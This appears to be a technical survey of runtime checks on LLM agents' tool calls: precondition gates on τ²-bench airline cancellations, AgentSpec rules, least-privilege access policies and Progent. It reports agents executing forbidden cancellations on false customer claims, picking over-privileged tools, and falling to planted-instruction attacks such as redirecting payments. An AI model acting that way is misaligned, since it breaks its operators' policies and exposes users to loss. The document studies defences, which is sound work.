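# Targeted Runtime Constraints on the Tool Use and Outputs of LLM Agents

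## What runtime constraints are and which failures they target

A runtime constraint is a check outside a language model that allows, refuses or changes an action when the model proposes it. Developers put these checks around agents, which are language models that work in a loop, calling software tools and reading the results until they finish a task. An agent on an airline's help desk, for example, might look up a booking, cancel it and write back to the customer. Someone writes a targeted constraint after seeing the agent do a particular wrong thing, or reading a policy that forbids it, and tries to stop that thing while affecting as little else as possible. Whether the check is worth writing depends on how much of the failure it removes and how much legitimate behaviour it disturbs.

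### The agent loop and where software can step in

The model itself only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, does everything else. On each turn the harness builds a context out of instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the results of earlier calls. The model reads this and produces either a message or a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool name and arguments. The harness delivers a message to the user. It executes a tool call, adds the result to the context and starts the next turn. There are four places in this loop where ordinary code can intervene:

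- Before the model decides, the harness chooses which instructions, tools and records go into the context.
- Before a tool call executes, the harness holds the call as plain data and can compare it with a rule or a database.
- After a result returns, the harness can screen the text for planted instructions, or strip parts of it, before the model reads it.
- Before a reply goes out, the harness can withhold or edit it.

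Changing what the model reads affects how likely it is to propose a bad action, while checking the proposed action determines whether it takes effect, however the model interpreted its context. The check has to happen before the tool runs to prevent a change such as a database write, because screening the tool's result or withholding the reply happens after the change has been made.

### A cancellation that should not have happened

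The running example comes from τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service test that Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) described in *τ²-Bench*. Its airline agent has six tools that read the booking database and six that write to it, and the prompt contains the airline's policy. If the passenger has already flown any part of the trip, the agent must hand the customer to a human. Otherwise it may cancel a reservation when at least one of four conditions holds:

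- the customer booked within the last 24 hours;
- the airline has cancelled the flight;
- the reservation is in business class;
- the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling.

The policy then warns the agent, "The API does not check that cancellation rules are met".

In task 48 of the benchmark, a customer asks to cancel a reservation and claims to have booked it that morning. According to SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a demonstration page from a maker of policy-enforcement software, the database shows a booking time 13 days earlier, and the correct outcome is no change to the database. Suppose the agent believes the customer and calls the cancellation tool with a real reservation number. The tool finds the reservation, marks it cancelled and returns the updated record. The agent then accurately tells the customer that the cancellation went through.

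The call in that run was valid and the tool raised no error, so nothing in the record marks a failure. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) calls such a tool policy-permissive, because it executes any well-formed call, including one that the written policy forbids. The result is a silent violation, a forbidden action that executes without an error. An operator could find it only by comparing the booking time with the policy afterwards. A stricter tool would have returned an error and left the reservation unchanged, and the agent could then have tried something else.

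In Reddy and colleagues' airline runs, 78% of the failures with gpt-4o-mini, a small and by now old model, were silent: they left the database wrong without any tool error. Stronger models handle the false booking time better, but not every variant of the problem. On SASY's page, Claude Opus 4.5 with the policy only in its prompt passed all five runs of task 48. It failed all five runs of task 43, in which a customer asks to cancel a basic-economy reservation after the agent has seen the customer's unrelated business-class reservation. Five runs per task on a vendor's page is thin evidence, but it suggests that which violation occurs depends on the model, and that a model that has read the policy may still not apply it to the right booking.

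Out-of-policy cancellations are one sort of failure among several that a check on tool calls can catch. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, sorted 1,702 calls that their checker stopped on τ²-bench, all from agents built on Qwen models of between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters. Some calls fell under more than one heading:

- Calls without authority were the commonest (572). In 338 of them the agent tried to write to the database before the customer had confirmed, and in 268 it acted on something that did not belong to the customer.
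- Calls that did not fit the agent's tool interface came next (551), nearly all from telecom agents trying to operate the customer's own phone.
- Calls in the wrong order (411) mostly meant acting before authenticating the customer or reading the record.
- Outright prohibitions (313) came mainly from the airline's rules, including those on cancellation.
- The remaining heading covers calls that clash with the current state, such as cancelling a flight that has already departed.

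All of these are things the agent proposed to do. A constraint is much less effective against omissions, because an agent that forgets to issue a refund proposes nothing for a check to block.

### What makes a constraint narrow

A narrow constraint applies to one tool, tests one condition and states its exceptions. For the airline it could look like this:

```
on cancel_reservation(reservation_id):
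    r = database[reservation_id]
    refuse if r has a flown segment
    allow  if now - r.created_at <= 24 hours
    allow  if the airline cancelled the flight
    allow  if r.cabin == "business"
    allow  if r.insurance == "yes"
    refuse otherwise
```

This is a gate, a deterministic check that runs before a tool call executes and either allows or rejects it. The gate looks up the booking time in the database, so the customer's claim about this morning doesn't affect the result. It also covers task 49, where the customer lies about having insurance.

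The gate's insurance check is looser than the airline's policy. The insurance covers cancellations only for health or weather reasons, but the reservation record has no field for the customer's reason. The gate therefore lets every insured booking through and leaves the model to judge the reason, so an insured customer who invents an illness still gets the cancellation. Refusing all insured bookings would close that gap but would also turn away customers who really are ill. Most narrow constraints involve a similar choice between allowing some invalid requests and blocking some valid ones, and the better choice depends on how common each kind is.

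The blunt alternative is to remove the tool, which works well where no legitimate task needs it but otherwise blocks useful work. Without a cancellation tool, the agent cannot cancel wrongly, but every eligible customer has to go to a human. Sankar and colleagues measured the effect of a similar restriction using DTap, a test in which attackers try to hijack the agent. Their agents could read the customer's own records and public data but could not write anything. This reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also reduced success on legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom part of the test, where legitimate tasks need no writes, success on those tasks did not change.

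### Four ways to correct the failure

An airline that discovers the bad cancellation could change the prompt, retrain the model, repair the tool or add a constraint.

Changing the prompt alters the model's input, for instance by adding an instruction to take the booking time from the record and never from the customer. This takes minutes, but it works only if the model applies the instruction on every call, and the cancellation rule was already in the prompt. Reddy and colleagues argue that prompting cannot help in the false-timestamp case because the customer has given the model false information. That seems too strong, since the true booking time was in a record the agent could read, and Opus 4.5 got the case right with only a prompt.

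Retraining changes the model's weights, so the better behaviour might carry over to cases nobody wrote down. But it requires training examples, computing power and access to the weights, which a company renting a model often lacks. It can also change behaviour unrelated to cancellations, and the company may have to retrain again when it moves to another model.

Repairing the tool means putting the rule in the cancellation software, so that a forbidden call returns an error no matter who makes it. The airline can do this only if it owns the software, but where it does, this is often the cleanest fix. Reddy and colleagues recommend either putting the policy inside the tool or skipping the gate where a tool already enforces the policy. However, the rule would also bind every other program and employee that uses the tool, including a supervisor with authority to make exceptions.

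A runtime constraint changes only the harness, not the model or the tool. Someone has to write it, give it access to current data and revise it whenever the policy changes, and any mistake in it affects legitimate customers. It can still improve performance substantially. With four gates, gpt-4o-mini's success rate on the airline tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%.

Whichever remedy the airline picks, it needs to test more than the case that went wrong. Changes to prompts, models or interfaces can affect behaviour that developers had already accepted, according to *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers that treats the model, programs, settings and tool interfaces as one software system.

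### Measuring the fix and the damage

Suppose an agent proposes 100 cancellations, of which the policy permits 80 and forbids 20. A constraint refuses 15, of which 12 are forbidden and 3 are permitted. A false block is a refusal of an action that the policy permits and the task needs, so the 3 permitted cancellations are false blocks if the customers' tasks needed them. The constraint's precision is the share of its refusals that stopped a violation, here 12 out of 15, or 80%.

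Precision does not measure how many violations the constraint missed. In this example, the constraint stopped 12 of 20 violations, or 60%. A version that refused only one call, correctly, would have a precision of 100% and be nearly useless. Precision also does not measure how often the constraint refuses legitimate requests, which here is 3 times in 80, or just under 4%.

Benign utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking it. If an agent completes 40 of 50 such tasks without the constraint and 39 with it, benign utility falls from 80% to 78%. The agent may have gained two tasks and lost three. A lost task is a regression if the agent failed it because of the constraint. Agents also vary from run to run, so a lost task isn't necessarily a regression. Reddy and colleagues therefore attribute a lost task to their gates only where a gate refused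 something.

The same variation motivates a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on a task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their runs. One always solves the same half of the tasks and never the others, so its pass^5 is 50%. The other has a 50% chance of success in each attempt at every task, so its pass^5 is (1/2)^5, or about 3%. An airline could plan for the first agent's failures because they always occur on the same tasks, but it could not predict which customers would get the wrong outcome from the second.

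To estimate pass^k from n runs of a task with c successes, evaluators compute

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and average over tasks. Four successes in five runs give 6/10 for k = 2, and zero for k = 5. In the airline runs without gates, gpt-4o-mini's figure dropped from 29.6% at k = 1 to 8.0% at k = 5, which means that it solved only four of the 50 tasks every time.

### Two test beds

Much of the evidence on constraints comes from two benchmarks. In one, τ²-bench, a second language model plays the customer, following a script the agent cannot see, and the agent has to serve that customer without breaking the written policy. At its release, τ²-bench had 50 airline, 115 retail and 114 telecom tasks. The version in a software library from UK Government BEIS also has a banking domain, where the agent must look up the policy in a collection of documents.

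*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that scoring in the airline and retail domains requires the final database to be correct and the agent to have told the customer what they needed to know. The database check makes the benchmark useful here because a silent violation leaves the database wrong even if the conversation went smoothly.

Errors by the simulated customer and faults in the answer keys add some noise to the scores. Annotators working for Barres and colleagues reviewed 100 airline conversations and found 13 customer errors serious enough to prevent success. Princeton HAL warns on its *Benchmark* page that 24 of the 50 tasks in the original airline set, from the predecessor τ-bench, have known grading or specification problems. Reddy and colleagues used a corrected set.

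The choice of tasks matters just as much. All five tasks on SASY's page should end with the database unchanged, so an agent with no write tools would leave it in the correct state every time. Such tasks can show that a constraint stops violations, but not whether it wrongly blocks writes the customer was entitled to.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests for a different danger, in which the user is honest and the task is ordinary, but an attacker has planted instructions in data the agent will read. A user might ask the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, and the file might contain an instruction to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark has 97 user tasks in four settings (an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking). Pairing each task with every attacker goal in the same setting yields 629 security cases.

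Debenedetti and colleagues report two metrics alongside benign utility. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share in which the attacker achieves their goal. They measure both with code that checks the state of the simulated environment. They avoided using a language model as judge because planted text that fools the agent might fool the judge too. The benchmark is still in use, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports results on it for 13 models from six providers.

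Narrow constraints are in one respect harder to apply in AgentDojo, because whether a bank transfer is legitimate depends on what the user asked for. The same payment can be the purpose of one task and theft in another. The airline's 24-hour rule is the same for every customer, so a single gate can enforce it from the database.

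## Preconditions checked before a tool call

A precondition is a condition that must hold before a tool call may execute. In Reddy and colleagues' definition, the gate that enforces it needs the tool's name, the arguments the model supplied and the current state of the database.

$$g(\text{tool}, \text{arguments}, \text{state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow}, \text{reject}\}$$

The function calls no language model and writes nothing, so the same call against the same state always gets the same verdict. It also reads only records that the agent could have looked up itself. A gate with access to the benchmark's answer key could score well without showing anything about how it would work for a real airline.

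In this form, the airline's cancellation gate and the harness code that runs it look as follows, with `eligible` standing for the conditions in the earlier sketch of the gate:

```
def cancellation_gate(tool, args, state):
    if tool != "cancel_reservation":
        return ALLOW
    r = state.reservations[args.reservation_id]
    if eligible(r, state.now):
        return ALLOW
    return REJECT("reservation is not eligible for cancellation")

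def run_tool(call, state):
    for gate in gates:
        verdict = gate(call.tool, call.args, state)
        if verdict is REJECT:
            return verdict.reason      # the tool never runs
    return execute(call)
```

The harness checks the gates in order and stops at the first one that rejects the call. The agent then receives the reason for the rejection in place of the tool's result, and can propose a different action.

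The code doesn't show what happens when a gate crashes. Reddy and colleagues made their gates fail-open, so the harness logs the error and lets the call through. This keeps a bug in a gate from blocking a legitimate customer. A fail-closed harness would refuse the call. If the lookup fails because the model invented a reservation number, failing open does no harm, since the cancellation tool will raise its own error. But if the lookup times out, failing open lets an ineligible cancellation through. Fail-closed seems the better default for changes that are hard to undo, though a database fault would then stop every cancellation.

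### One refused call and one allowed call

Suppose the agent in task 48 believes the customer's false booking time and calls `cancel_reservation`. The gate fetches the record and finds that the booking is 13 days old. None of the other conditions holds either, so the gate rejects the call and the reservation stays as it was. In Reddy and colleagues' runs with gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1, agents with gates solved this task 16 times out of 16, while agents without them solved it at most once in 16.

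One example of an allowed call is in task 7, which *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) discusses in its own study of a gate on the same airline tasks. The customer's reservation initially meets none of the cancellation conditions. The benchmark's reference solution upgrades it to business class and then cancels it. The record shows business class by the time the agent calls the cancellation tool, so the gate allows the call. It would have refused the same call, with identical arguments, before the upgrade.

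The task also shows that reference solutions can be wrong. In an older version of the benchmark, the solution to task 7 cancelled the reservation without the upgrade, which the policy forbids. Zhang and colleagues dropped the rule about flown segments from their gate because some reference solutions cancel trips that the customer has partly flown, even though the written policy sends those customers to a human.

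Some pre-execution checks examine only the call, not the database. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) scans a call's arguments for 22 suspicious patterns, such as database commands hidden in a text field or paths to password files. It can allow a call, block it, or hold it for a human reviewer. It blocked all 48 attacks in its developers' own test suite and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 ordinary calls. The 6 were legitimate database queries containing an "or". This approach works well when the danger is visible in the call, but it would not help with task 48, where the only argument is a valid reservation number.

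### AgentSpec: trigger, predicate, enforcement

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing constraints separately from the agent's code. Each rule names a trigger (the event that activates it), some predicates (true-or-false tests) and an enforcement (what to do if every predicate is true). The airline's rule could look like this:

```
rule @check_cancellation
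trigger cancel_reservation
check
    !eligible_for_cancellation
enforce
    llm_self_examine
end
```

The predicates describe the forbidden case, so adding one narrows the rule. One of Wang and colleagues' rules for a coding agent applies only when a program fetches data from a site outside an approved list and then prints or saves it. The predicates are ordinary Python functions, and a person still has to write functions such as `eligible_for_cancellation` correctly.

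A trigger can be a proposed action, a change in the agent's surroundings (such as a self-driving car detecting a pedestrian) or the end of the task. There are four enforcements. `stop` ends the run, `user_inspection` asks the user whether to go ahead, `invoke_action` performs an action the rule's author chose in advance, and `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule it broke and has it plan again.

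For the airline, stopping the run would abandon the customer mid-conversation. User inspection would put the question to the customer who gave the false booking time. Invoking an action could transfer the customer to a human. Self-examination is closest to the gate above, because the model learns that its call failed and proposes another.

Wang and colleagues tested the language on three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. Their counts add up to 422 attempts to run code, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. The paper claims over 90%, which is consistent with leaving out two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw the instruction asked for. That gives 333 out of 364. For side-channel vulnerabilities, the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs and let 58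 through as harmless, so the precision was about 83%.

The second agent controlled a simulated household robot. Rules reduced the share of hazardous instructions it carried out from as much as 79% in a category to zero in all ten categories. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a net loss of about one in 13 of the safe tasks it used to complete. A single rule covered 96 of the 250 risky cases by stopping the robot from pouring liquid onto anything outside a list of objects that may get wet. The number of safe tasks this rule blocks depends largely on the length of the list, because the robot can't water a plant that isn't on it.

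The third was driving software, tested in eight scenarios where it had previously broken a traffic law or become stuck. With rules taken from earlier work, it complied in every run.

These results mostly concern known hazards. Wang and colleagues wrote the coding rules from the test set's descriptions of the risks. This is a fair test of whether a targeted rule can stop its target, but it provides little evidence about risks nobody described. They also had o1, an older OpenAI model, write rules from examples, and one of those rules banned pouring altogether.

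The checks add little delay. Evaluating the predicates took one to three milliseconds, while an agent's whole run took 10 to 25 seconds.

### Four gates on fifty airline tasks

Wang and colleagues mainly measured whether rules stop bad actions, and the rules caused a small loss of useful work. Reddy and colleagues asked whether gates could help the agent complete more tasks. This is possible on the airline benchmark because a forbidden write leaves the database in the wrong state, which fails the task.

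Reddy and colleagues ran each of the 50 tasks five times with gates and five times without, for 250 runs per condition. The agent was gpt-4o-mini, and gpt-4.1 played the customer. The benchmark scores a run by replaying the agent's tool calls in a fresh copy of the database. The replay has no gates, so a cancellation that a gate had blocked would have taken effect there. To prevent this, Reddy and colleagues removed rejected calls from the log before scoring.

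Their suite had four gates:

- The cancellation gate blocks ineligible cancellations.
- The baggage gate blocks updates that charge wrongly for free bags or remove bags against the policy.
- The passenger-count gate blocks any change to the number of passengers on a booking.
- The read-before-write gate blocks a write to any record that the agent hasn't read in the current session.

The suite raised the number of successful runs from 74 (29.6%) to 105 (42.0%). Resampling the 50 tasks 20,000 times gave a 95% interval of 4.0 to 21.2 percentage points for the gain. When the experiment was repeated with 15 new random seeds per task, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, a gain of 12.3 points with an interval of 4.1 to 21.3.

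The replication makes it unlikely that lucky seeds produced the result. But tripling the number of runs left the interval as wide as before, at 17.2 points. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how the gain would change with different tasks, and more runs of the same 50 tasks can't reduce that.

The gain is larger on the stricter pass^k measure:

| Condition | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
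|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 29.6% | 16.8% | 11.6% | 9.2% | 8.0% |
| Four gates | 42.0% | 33.2% | 29.4% | 27.2% | 26.0% |

At k = 5, the agent solved 13 of the 50 tasks on all five attempts, instead of 4. It makes sense that a deterministic check would help most here, because if a model acts on a false claim in two of five attempts, a gate that catches both can make the task reliable.

Reddy and colleagues also tried the same suite on gpt-5.2, a stronger model. Success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, with an interval of 0.4 to 20.8 points for the gain. They call this suggestive because they ran each task only five times and did not replicate the result. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, on episodes meant to draw out a policy violation. The model executed a violating call in 13% to 15% of episodes with the policy in its prompt, and in more than 98% without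 it. So there are still violations for a gate to catch, but this result doesn't show how much the four airline gates would help a current model.

### Where the gain came from

A gate can change a run only by refusing something in it. Reddy and colleagues use this to break the overall gain into two parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} \approx p_{\text{fire}} \times \Delta_{\text{fire}}$$

Here $p_{\text{fire}}$ is the share of runs in which a gate fires (blocks a call), and $\Delta_{\text{fire}}$ is the gain in success rate in those runs. If gates fire in a tenth of runs and raise the success rate in those runs by 50 percentage points, the overall gain is 5 points.

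Checking this against the gpt-4o-mini data takes a little care. The gates made 132 refusals, spread over 83 of the 250 runs. But there is no way to look up how those same 83 runs would have ended without gates, since a second run of the task can go differently from the start. Reddy and colleagues therefore compared tasks. In 26 of the 50 tasks, a gate fired in at least one of the five runs. On those tasks, successes rose from 18 to 43 out of 130, or 19.2 points. The formula gives

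$$\frac{26}{50} \times 19.2 \approx 10.0 \text{ points,}$$

which is short of the measured 12.4. The other 2.4 points come from the 24 tasks where no gate ever fired. Successes rose there too, from 56 to 62 out of 120, and $\frac{24}{50} \times 5.0 = 2.4$.

Gates that refused nothing can't have caused that second rise, and its interval includes zero (−5.0 to +14.2 points). This suggests that the gates contributed closer to 10 points than to 12.4, though chance could also have raised or lowered the results on the other 26 tasks.

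For gpt-5.2, gates fired on 18 tasks, where successes rose from 30 to 60 out of 90. That contributes $\frac{18}{50} \times 33.3 = 12.0$ points to the overall gain. The other 32 tasks lowered it by 1.6 points, which gives the measured 10.4. The stronger model triggered the gates on fewer tasks but recovered more often when it did.

The decomposition also shows that reporting only selected tasks can exaggerate the benefit of the gates. On eight tasks that Reddy and colleagues chose for their many violations, the same gpt-4o-mini runs show a gain of 30.0 points, more than twice the gain across the benchmark.

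### Auditing each gate

Reddy and colleagues then pooled the refusals from their runs and checked each one against the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a refusal as correct if the reference solution doesn't make the refused write, and as a false block if it does. They also removed each gate in turn to see how success changed. The audit covers the suite's four gates and a fifth, for basic-economy bookings, that they left out of the suite.

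| Gate | Precision | Correct refusals | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 100% | 161 of 161 | −2 |
| Passenger count | 100% | 9 of 9 | +4 |
| Basic economy | 83% | 15 of 18 | +6 |
| Read before write | 78% | 70 of 90 | +3 |
| Baggage | 5% | 2 of 42 | +3 |

The cancellation gate made more correct refusals than the other four gates combined, and was the only one whose removal lowered success. Reddy and colleagues conclude that it accounted for almost all of the gain.

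That is probably right, but the last column is weak evidence for it, and the 161 correct refusals are better evidence. The paper gives no unit or interval for the column's figures, and a loss of 2 looks small beside an overall gain of 12.4 points. Removing the passenger-count gate supposedly raised success by 4, although that gate never made a false block. A larger suite of six gates, which the paper presents as an upper bound, reached 46.0%, which is odd if nearly every gate does harm. Much of the column may be run-to-run noise.

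The baggage gate is the clearest failure. In 40 of its 42 refusals, it blocked a baggage update that the reference solution makes. The headline suite included this gate, so the rise to 42.0% happened despite it. A gate with a wrong rule consistently refuses the wrong calls, and an operator who looked only at the overall gain would have missed this failure.

Some false blocks are also easier to recover from than others. When the read-before-write gate blocks a correct update because the agent skipped a lookup, the agent can read the record and repeat the call. If the baggage gate's rule is wrong, retrying doesn't help, because the gate blocks every correct attempt.

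Comparing refusals with a reference solution only approximates checking whether the policy forbade the call. If an agent tries to cancel the wrong customer's booking and the gate refuses for a mistaken reason, the refusal still counts as correct. The comparison can also count a proper refusal as a false block if it ignores the order of calls. In task 32, the reference solution upgrades a basic-economy booking and then changes its flights. Zhang and colleagues' agent tried to change the flights first, and the gate properly refused.

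### Regressions, and tools that already refuse

With gpt-5.2, adding the gates also lowered the agent's success rate on three tasks where they fired. Reddy and colleagues count these drops as real harm, and note that they selected the suite using gpt-4o-mini, which makes different mistakes. Success also fell on a few other tasks where the gates refused nothing, and they attribute those drops to variation between runs.

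When an agent passes a task without a gate but fails the matching run with it, the gate is not necessarily the cause. Zhang and colleagues found ten such cases with their agent, and in six of them the gate had refused nothing.

An agent may also fail a task after a correct refusal. On task 39, the gate repeatedly blocked gpt-4o-mini's calls, but the model never found a permitted plan, and it failed all five runs.

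The benchmark's retail tasks served as a control because the retail tools already enforce many of their own rules. The tool that cancels an order, for example, returns an error unless the order is still pending and the reason is valid, so there are no silent violations left for a gate to prevent. On eight retail tasks, adding gates reduced successful runs from 40 to 37 out of 64. The interval for the difference includes zero, but Reddy and colleagues traced most of the drop to a bug in their gate, which blocked corrected retries that the tool would have accepted.

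A second control used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a general test of tool use. In this test, the gate checked only that the tool the model called existed, and it never fired in 200 entries. The success rate was 52.5% without the gate and 51.0% with it. Since the gate did nothing, the 1.5-point difference gives some idea of how much scores vary by chance.

### When a gate is likely to help

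The airline has permissive tools, rules that code can check using the database, and customers who push the agent to break those rules. All three seem necessary for a precondition check to raise task success.

The retail control covers the first condition. For the second, the call and the current records must contain enough information to determine whether the call is allowed. *PROBE* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often this is possible. Of the 20 policies in its simulated flight-booking service, 16 had deterministic checks and four needed judgement, including whether the customer had explicitly confirmed a change. However, some of the 16 apply to the agent's replies rather than its tool calls, and the researchers wrote the policies themselves, so the proportion could be quite different for a real company's policies.

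Many serious mistakes break no rule. If a customer asks for the morning flight and the agent books the evening one, the rules allow both bookings, and nothing in the database shows which one the customer wanted. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in the telecom tasks, where one of their agents made writes outside the reference solution in 54% of runs, most often by turning on roaming that nobody had requested. The account's state permitted all of these changes, so a gate that checked that state could not block them.

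The third condition depends on the agent as much as on the customers. Zhang and colleagues measured it by replaying finished runs without a gate through their rules and counting how many contained a call that the rules would have refused:

| Agent | Runs with a refusable call | Success without gate | Success with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 3.5% | 73.0% | 75.5% |
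| Qwen3.5-9B | 3% | 71.0% | not run |

The interval for the gain is 4 to 26 points for Qwen3-235B and includes zero for Qwen3.6-35B. Qwen3.6-35B still made wrong writes in 57 of 200 runs, but in 38 of those it made the right kind of call with the wrong flight, payment or passenger. Model size is evidently a poor guide to how often a model attempts forbidden writes, since the largest of the three attempted by far the most.

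An operator could run the same replay with only old logs and the gate's code to find the share of runs in which the gate would fire before deploying it. Zhang and colleagues had decided beforehand to test a gate on Qwen3.5-9B only if at least 15% of its runs contained something to catch. Fewer did, so they skipped the test. That threshold makes sense for a study of task success, but an airline might still want the gate at 3% if one forbidden cancellation costs enough. With the gate, the number of Qwen3.6-35B's forbidden writes that took effect fell from 7 to zero, while its overall success rate barely changed.

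Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark that met all the conditions but found none. The closest was WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks with permissive tools and cooperative users. Only one of the five gates tested on it ever fired.

### Would a better prompt have done as well?

Reddy and colleagues gave the agent without gates the airline's policy in its prompt, but they did not test a prompt that restates the gated rules forcefully, or an extra step in which the model reviews its own plan. Adding a few sentences to the prompt might have produced some of the 12.4-point gain. The gates also return a reason when they block a call, and part of the gain may come from that message rather than from the block.

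Zhang and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-235B gets part of the way to an answer. They used a model to turn the airline's policy into 16 rules, an approach that *NOMOS* (2026) also takes, and applied the same rules at different strengths. Every version of the agent had the full policy in its prompt, and each did 100 runs:

| How the rules reached the agent | Success | Forbidden writes executed |
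|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 39% | 26 |
| Facts and rule verdicts shown beside each record | 52% | 4 |
| First attempt refused with a reason, identical repeat allowed | 49% | 8 |
| Gate | 54% | 0 |

The three stronger versions are too close in task success to rank. Most of the benefit seems to come from giving the model the relevant fact when it needs it, for instance that a booking is 13 days old and doesn't qualify. The versions do differ in how many violations got through. The agent once made a write even though the record carried a notice that it was not permitted. When repeating a call could override the refusal, the agent sometimes gave in to a persistent customer and repeated the call.

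This still doesn't test prompting alone, because showing a verdict beside each record requires the same rule code and database access as a gate. A developer who has built that display has already done most of the work of building a gate. It is still unknown whether a carefully worded prompt without such code would close the gap on the airline tasks.

Reddy and colleagues also wrote their gates from the airline's policy and tested them on the same airline's tasks, and their replication changed the seeds but not the tasks. They suggest freezing the gates and testing them on tasks that nobody saw while writing the gates. The cancellation gate would probably pass this test, because it encodes a short written rule and none of its 161 refusals was a false block. It is harder to be confident about the full suite, because one of its four gates was wrong 95% of the time even on tasks that were available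 when it was written.

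## Access policies on tools, arguments and resources

Each gate in the previous section blocks one known mistake and allows everything else. An access policy sets rules for which tools, arguments and resources the agent may use, and usually refuses anything the rules don't cover. With that default, a missing permission blocks a legitimate request, whereas a missing gate lets a violation through. Access policies apply least privilege, a long-standing principle of computer security under which a program gets only the access its current task needs.

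The rules typically check the tool's name and the call's arguments, without looking anything up in a database. An airline could use them to stop an agent that only answers baggage questions from calling the cancellation tool, but an agent that handles cancellations would still need the cancellation gate.

### Agents choose stronger tools than they need

Access policies would matter less if agents kept to least privilege on their own. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using 544 simulated scenarios. Each gave the agent a task and six tools, three with narrow permissions and three with broad ones. To answer a question about a calendar, for instance, an agent might choose between a tool that reads the calendar and one that opens the whole workspace, including email and files. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that every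 tool could complete the task by itself.

The researchers made the narrow tools fail with temporary faults such as connection errors and gave the agent up to five turns. They counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a broad tool before trying every narrow tool.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failures made the behaviour more common. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 after one narrow tool failed and in 35 after two failed. Those 35 may not all have been mistakes, since an agent that has seen two similar tools fail has some reason to try a different kind.

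A system prompt telling the agent to prefer minimal permissions reduced the over-privileged rate, but it worked less well once tools began to fail. Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its over-privileged rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at tool privileges lowered Qwen3-8B's over-privileged rate to 27.0% of scenarios.

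An access policy that omits the broad tools would reduce the rate to zero. It would also block very little useful work in these scenarios, because the researchers built them so that a narrow tool always suffices. In real tasks a narrow tool may not suffice, and a policy that grants too little access can stop most of the useful work, as the read-only restriction described earlier did.

### How a policy decides a call

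Suppose a user asks an agent to look through recent email and send Alice a summary in a chat application. A policy for this task could be:

```
allow  read_emails    when count <= 20
allow  send_message   when recipient == "alice"
forbid send_message   when text contains a web link
otherwise refuse
```

Each rule has an effect (allow or forbid), a tool and a condition on the arguments. Conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, match a text pattern, or combine several such tests. The policy treats some possible calls as follows:

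| Proposed call | Rules that match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the last 10 emails | allow | runs |
| Read the last 500 emails | none | refused |
| Message Alice with a plain summary | allow | runs |
| Message Alice with a link in the text | allow and forbid | refused |
| Message Bob | none | refused |
| Send an email to an outside address | none | refused |

The fourth call matches two conflicting rules, so the policy needs an order of precedence. Here forbid rules take precedence, which is the cautious choice and makes the order of the lines irrelevant. If the first matching line decided, the call would send the link, because the allow rule is above the forbid rule.

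The last line sets the default for calls that no rule matches. If the developer later adds a tool for deleting email, the agent can't use it until someone writes an allow rule. If the default were to allow calls, the agent could use the new tool until someone remembered to forbid it.

The default also determines what happens when a rule contains a mistake. In one set of rules that *NOMOS* describes for AgentDojo's office workspace, a forbid rule tested an argument called `recipient`, but the email tool's argument was called `recipients`, so the rule never refused an email. Most other rules in the set had similar faults, and attacks succeeded in 7.7% of cases, about the same as the 7.3% with no defence. The same mistake in an allow rule would have blocked every email, and users would have noticed quickly.

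Even a correct policy can't stop an attack that uses only the calls the task needs. Suppose the task is to send Alice a summary of recent email. An email with planted instructions might get the agent to send her a false summary or private details from another message. Either way, the agent reads recent email and messages Alice, and the policy permits both. A policy on tool calls also doesn't check what the agent writes in its reply to the user.

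### Progent: a new policy for every task

The policy above suits a single request, and nobody can write one by hand for every request a user might make. Progent, a framework for controlling agents' tool calls, gives the writing to a language model and the enforcement to ordinary code. It works in six steps:

1. A model reads the user's request and the list of tools and writes the first policy. At this point it hasn't read any emails, files or web pages, so text that an attacker planted there can't affect the result.
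2. When the agent proposes a call, code tests it against the forbid rules, then the allow rules, and refuses it if nothing matches.
3. After a refusal, the harness normally returns the reason to the agent with a reminder of the user's task. A rule's author can choose to end the run or ask the user instead.
4. After each call, a model judges whether the result could justify changing the policy. It sees the request and the call but not the result, which might contain planted text.
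5. If a change seems warranted, a model reads the result and drafts a new policy.
6. A solver compares the draft with the current policy. A draft that permits nothing new takes effect immediately, and any other draft needs approval.

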